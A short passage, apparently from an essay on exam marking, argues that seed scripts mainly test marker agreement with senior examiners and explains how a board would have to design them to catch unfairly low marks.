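But seeds mainly test whether a marker agrees with the senior examiners. A board will naturally prefer papers the examiners agreed on easily, so papers that are original, or brilliant but badly organised, are likely to be rare. To test for false rejections, the board would have to include such papers deliberately, after several experts had judged each one without time pressure. It would also have to count scores that are too low separately, because scores that are too high can cancel them out in an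 average.
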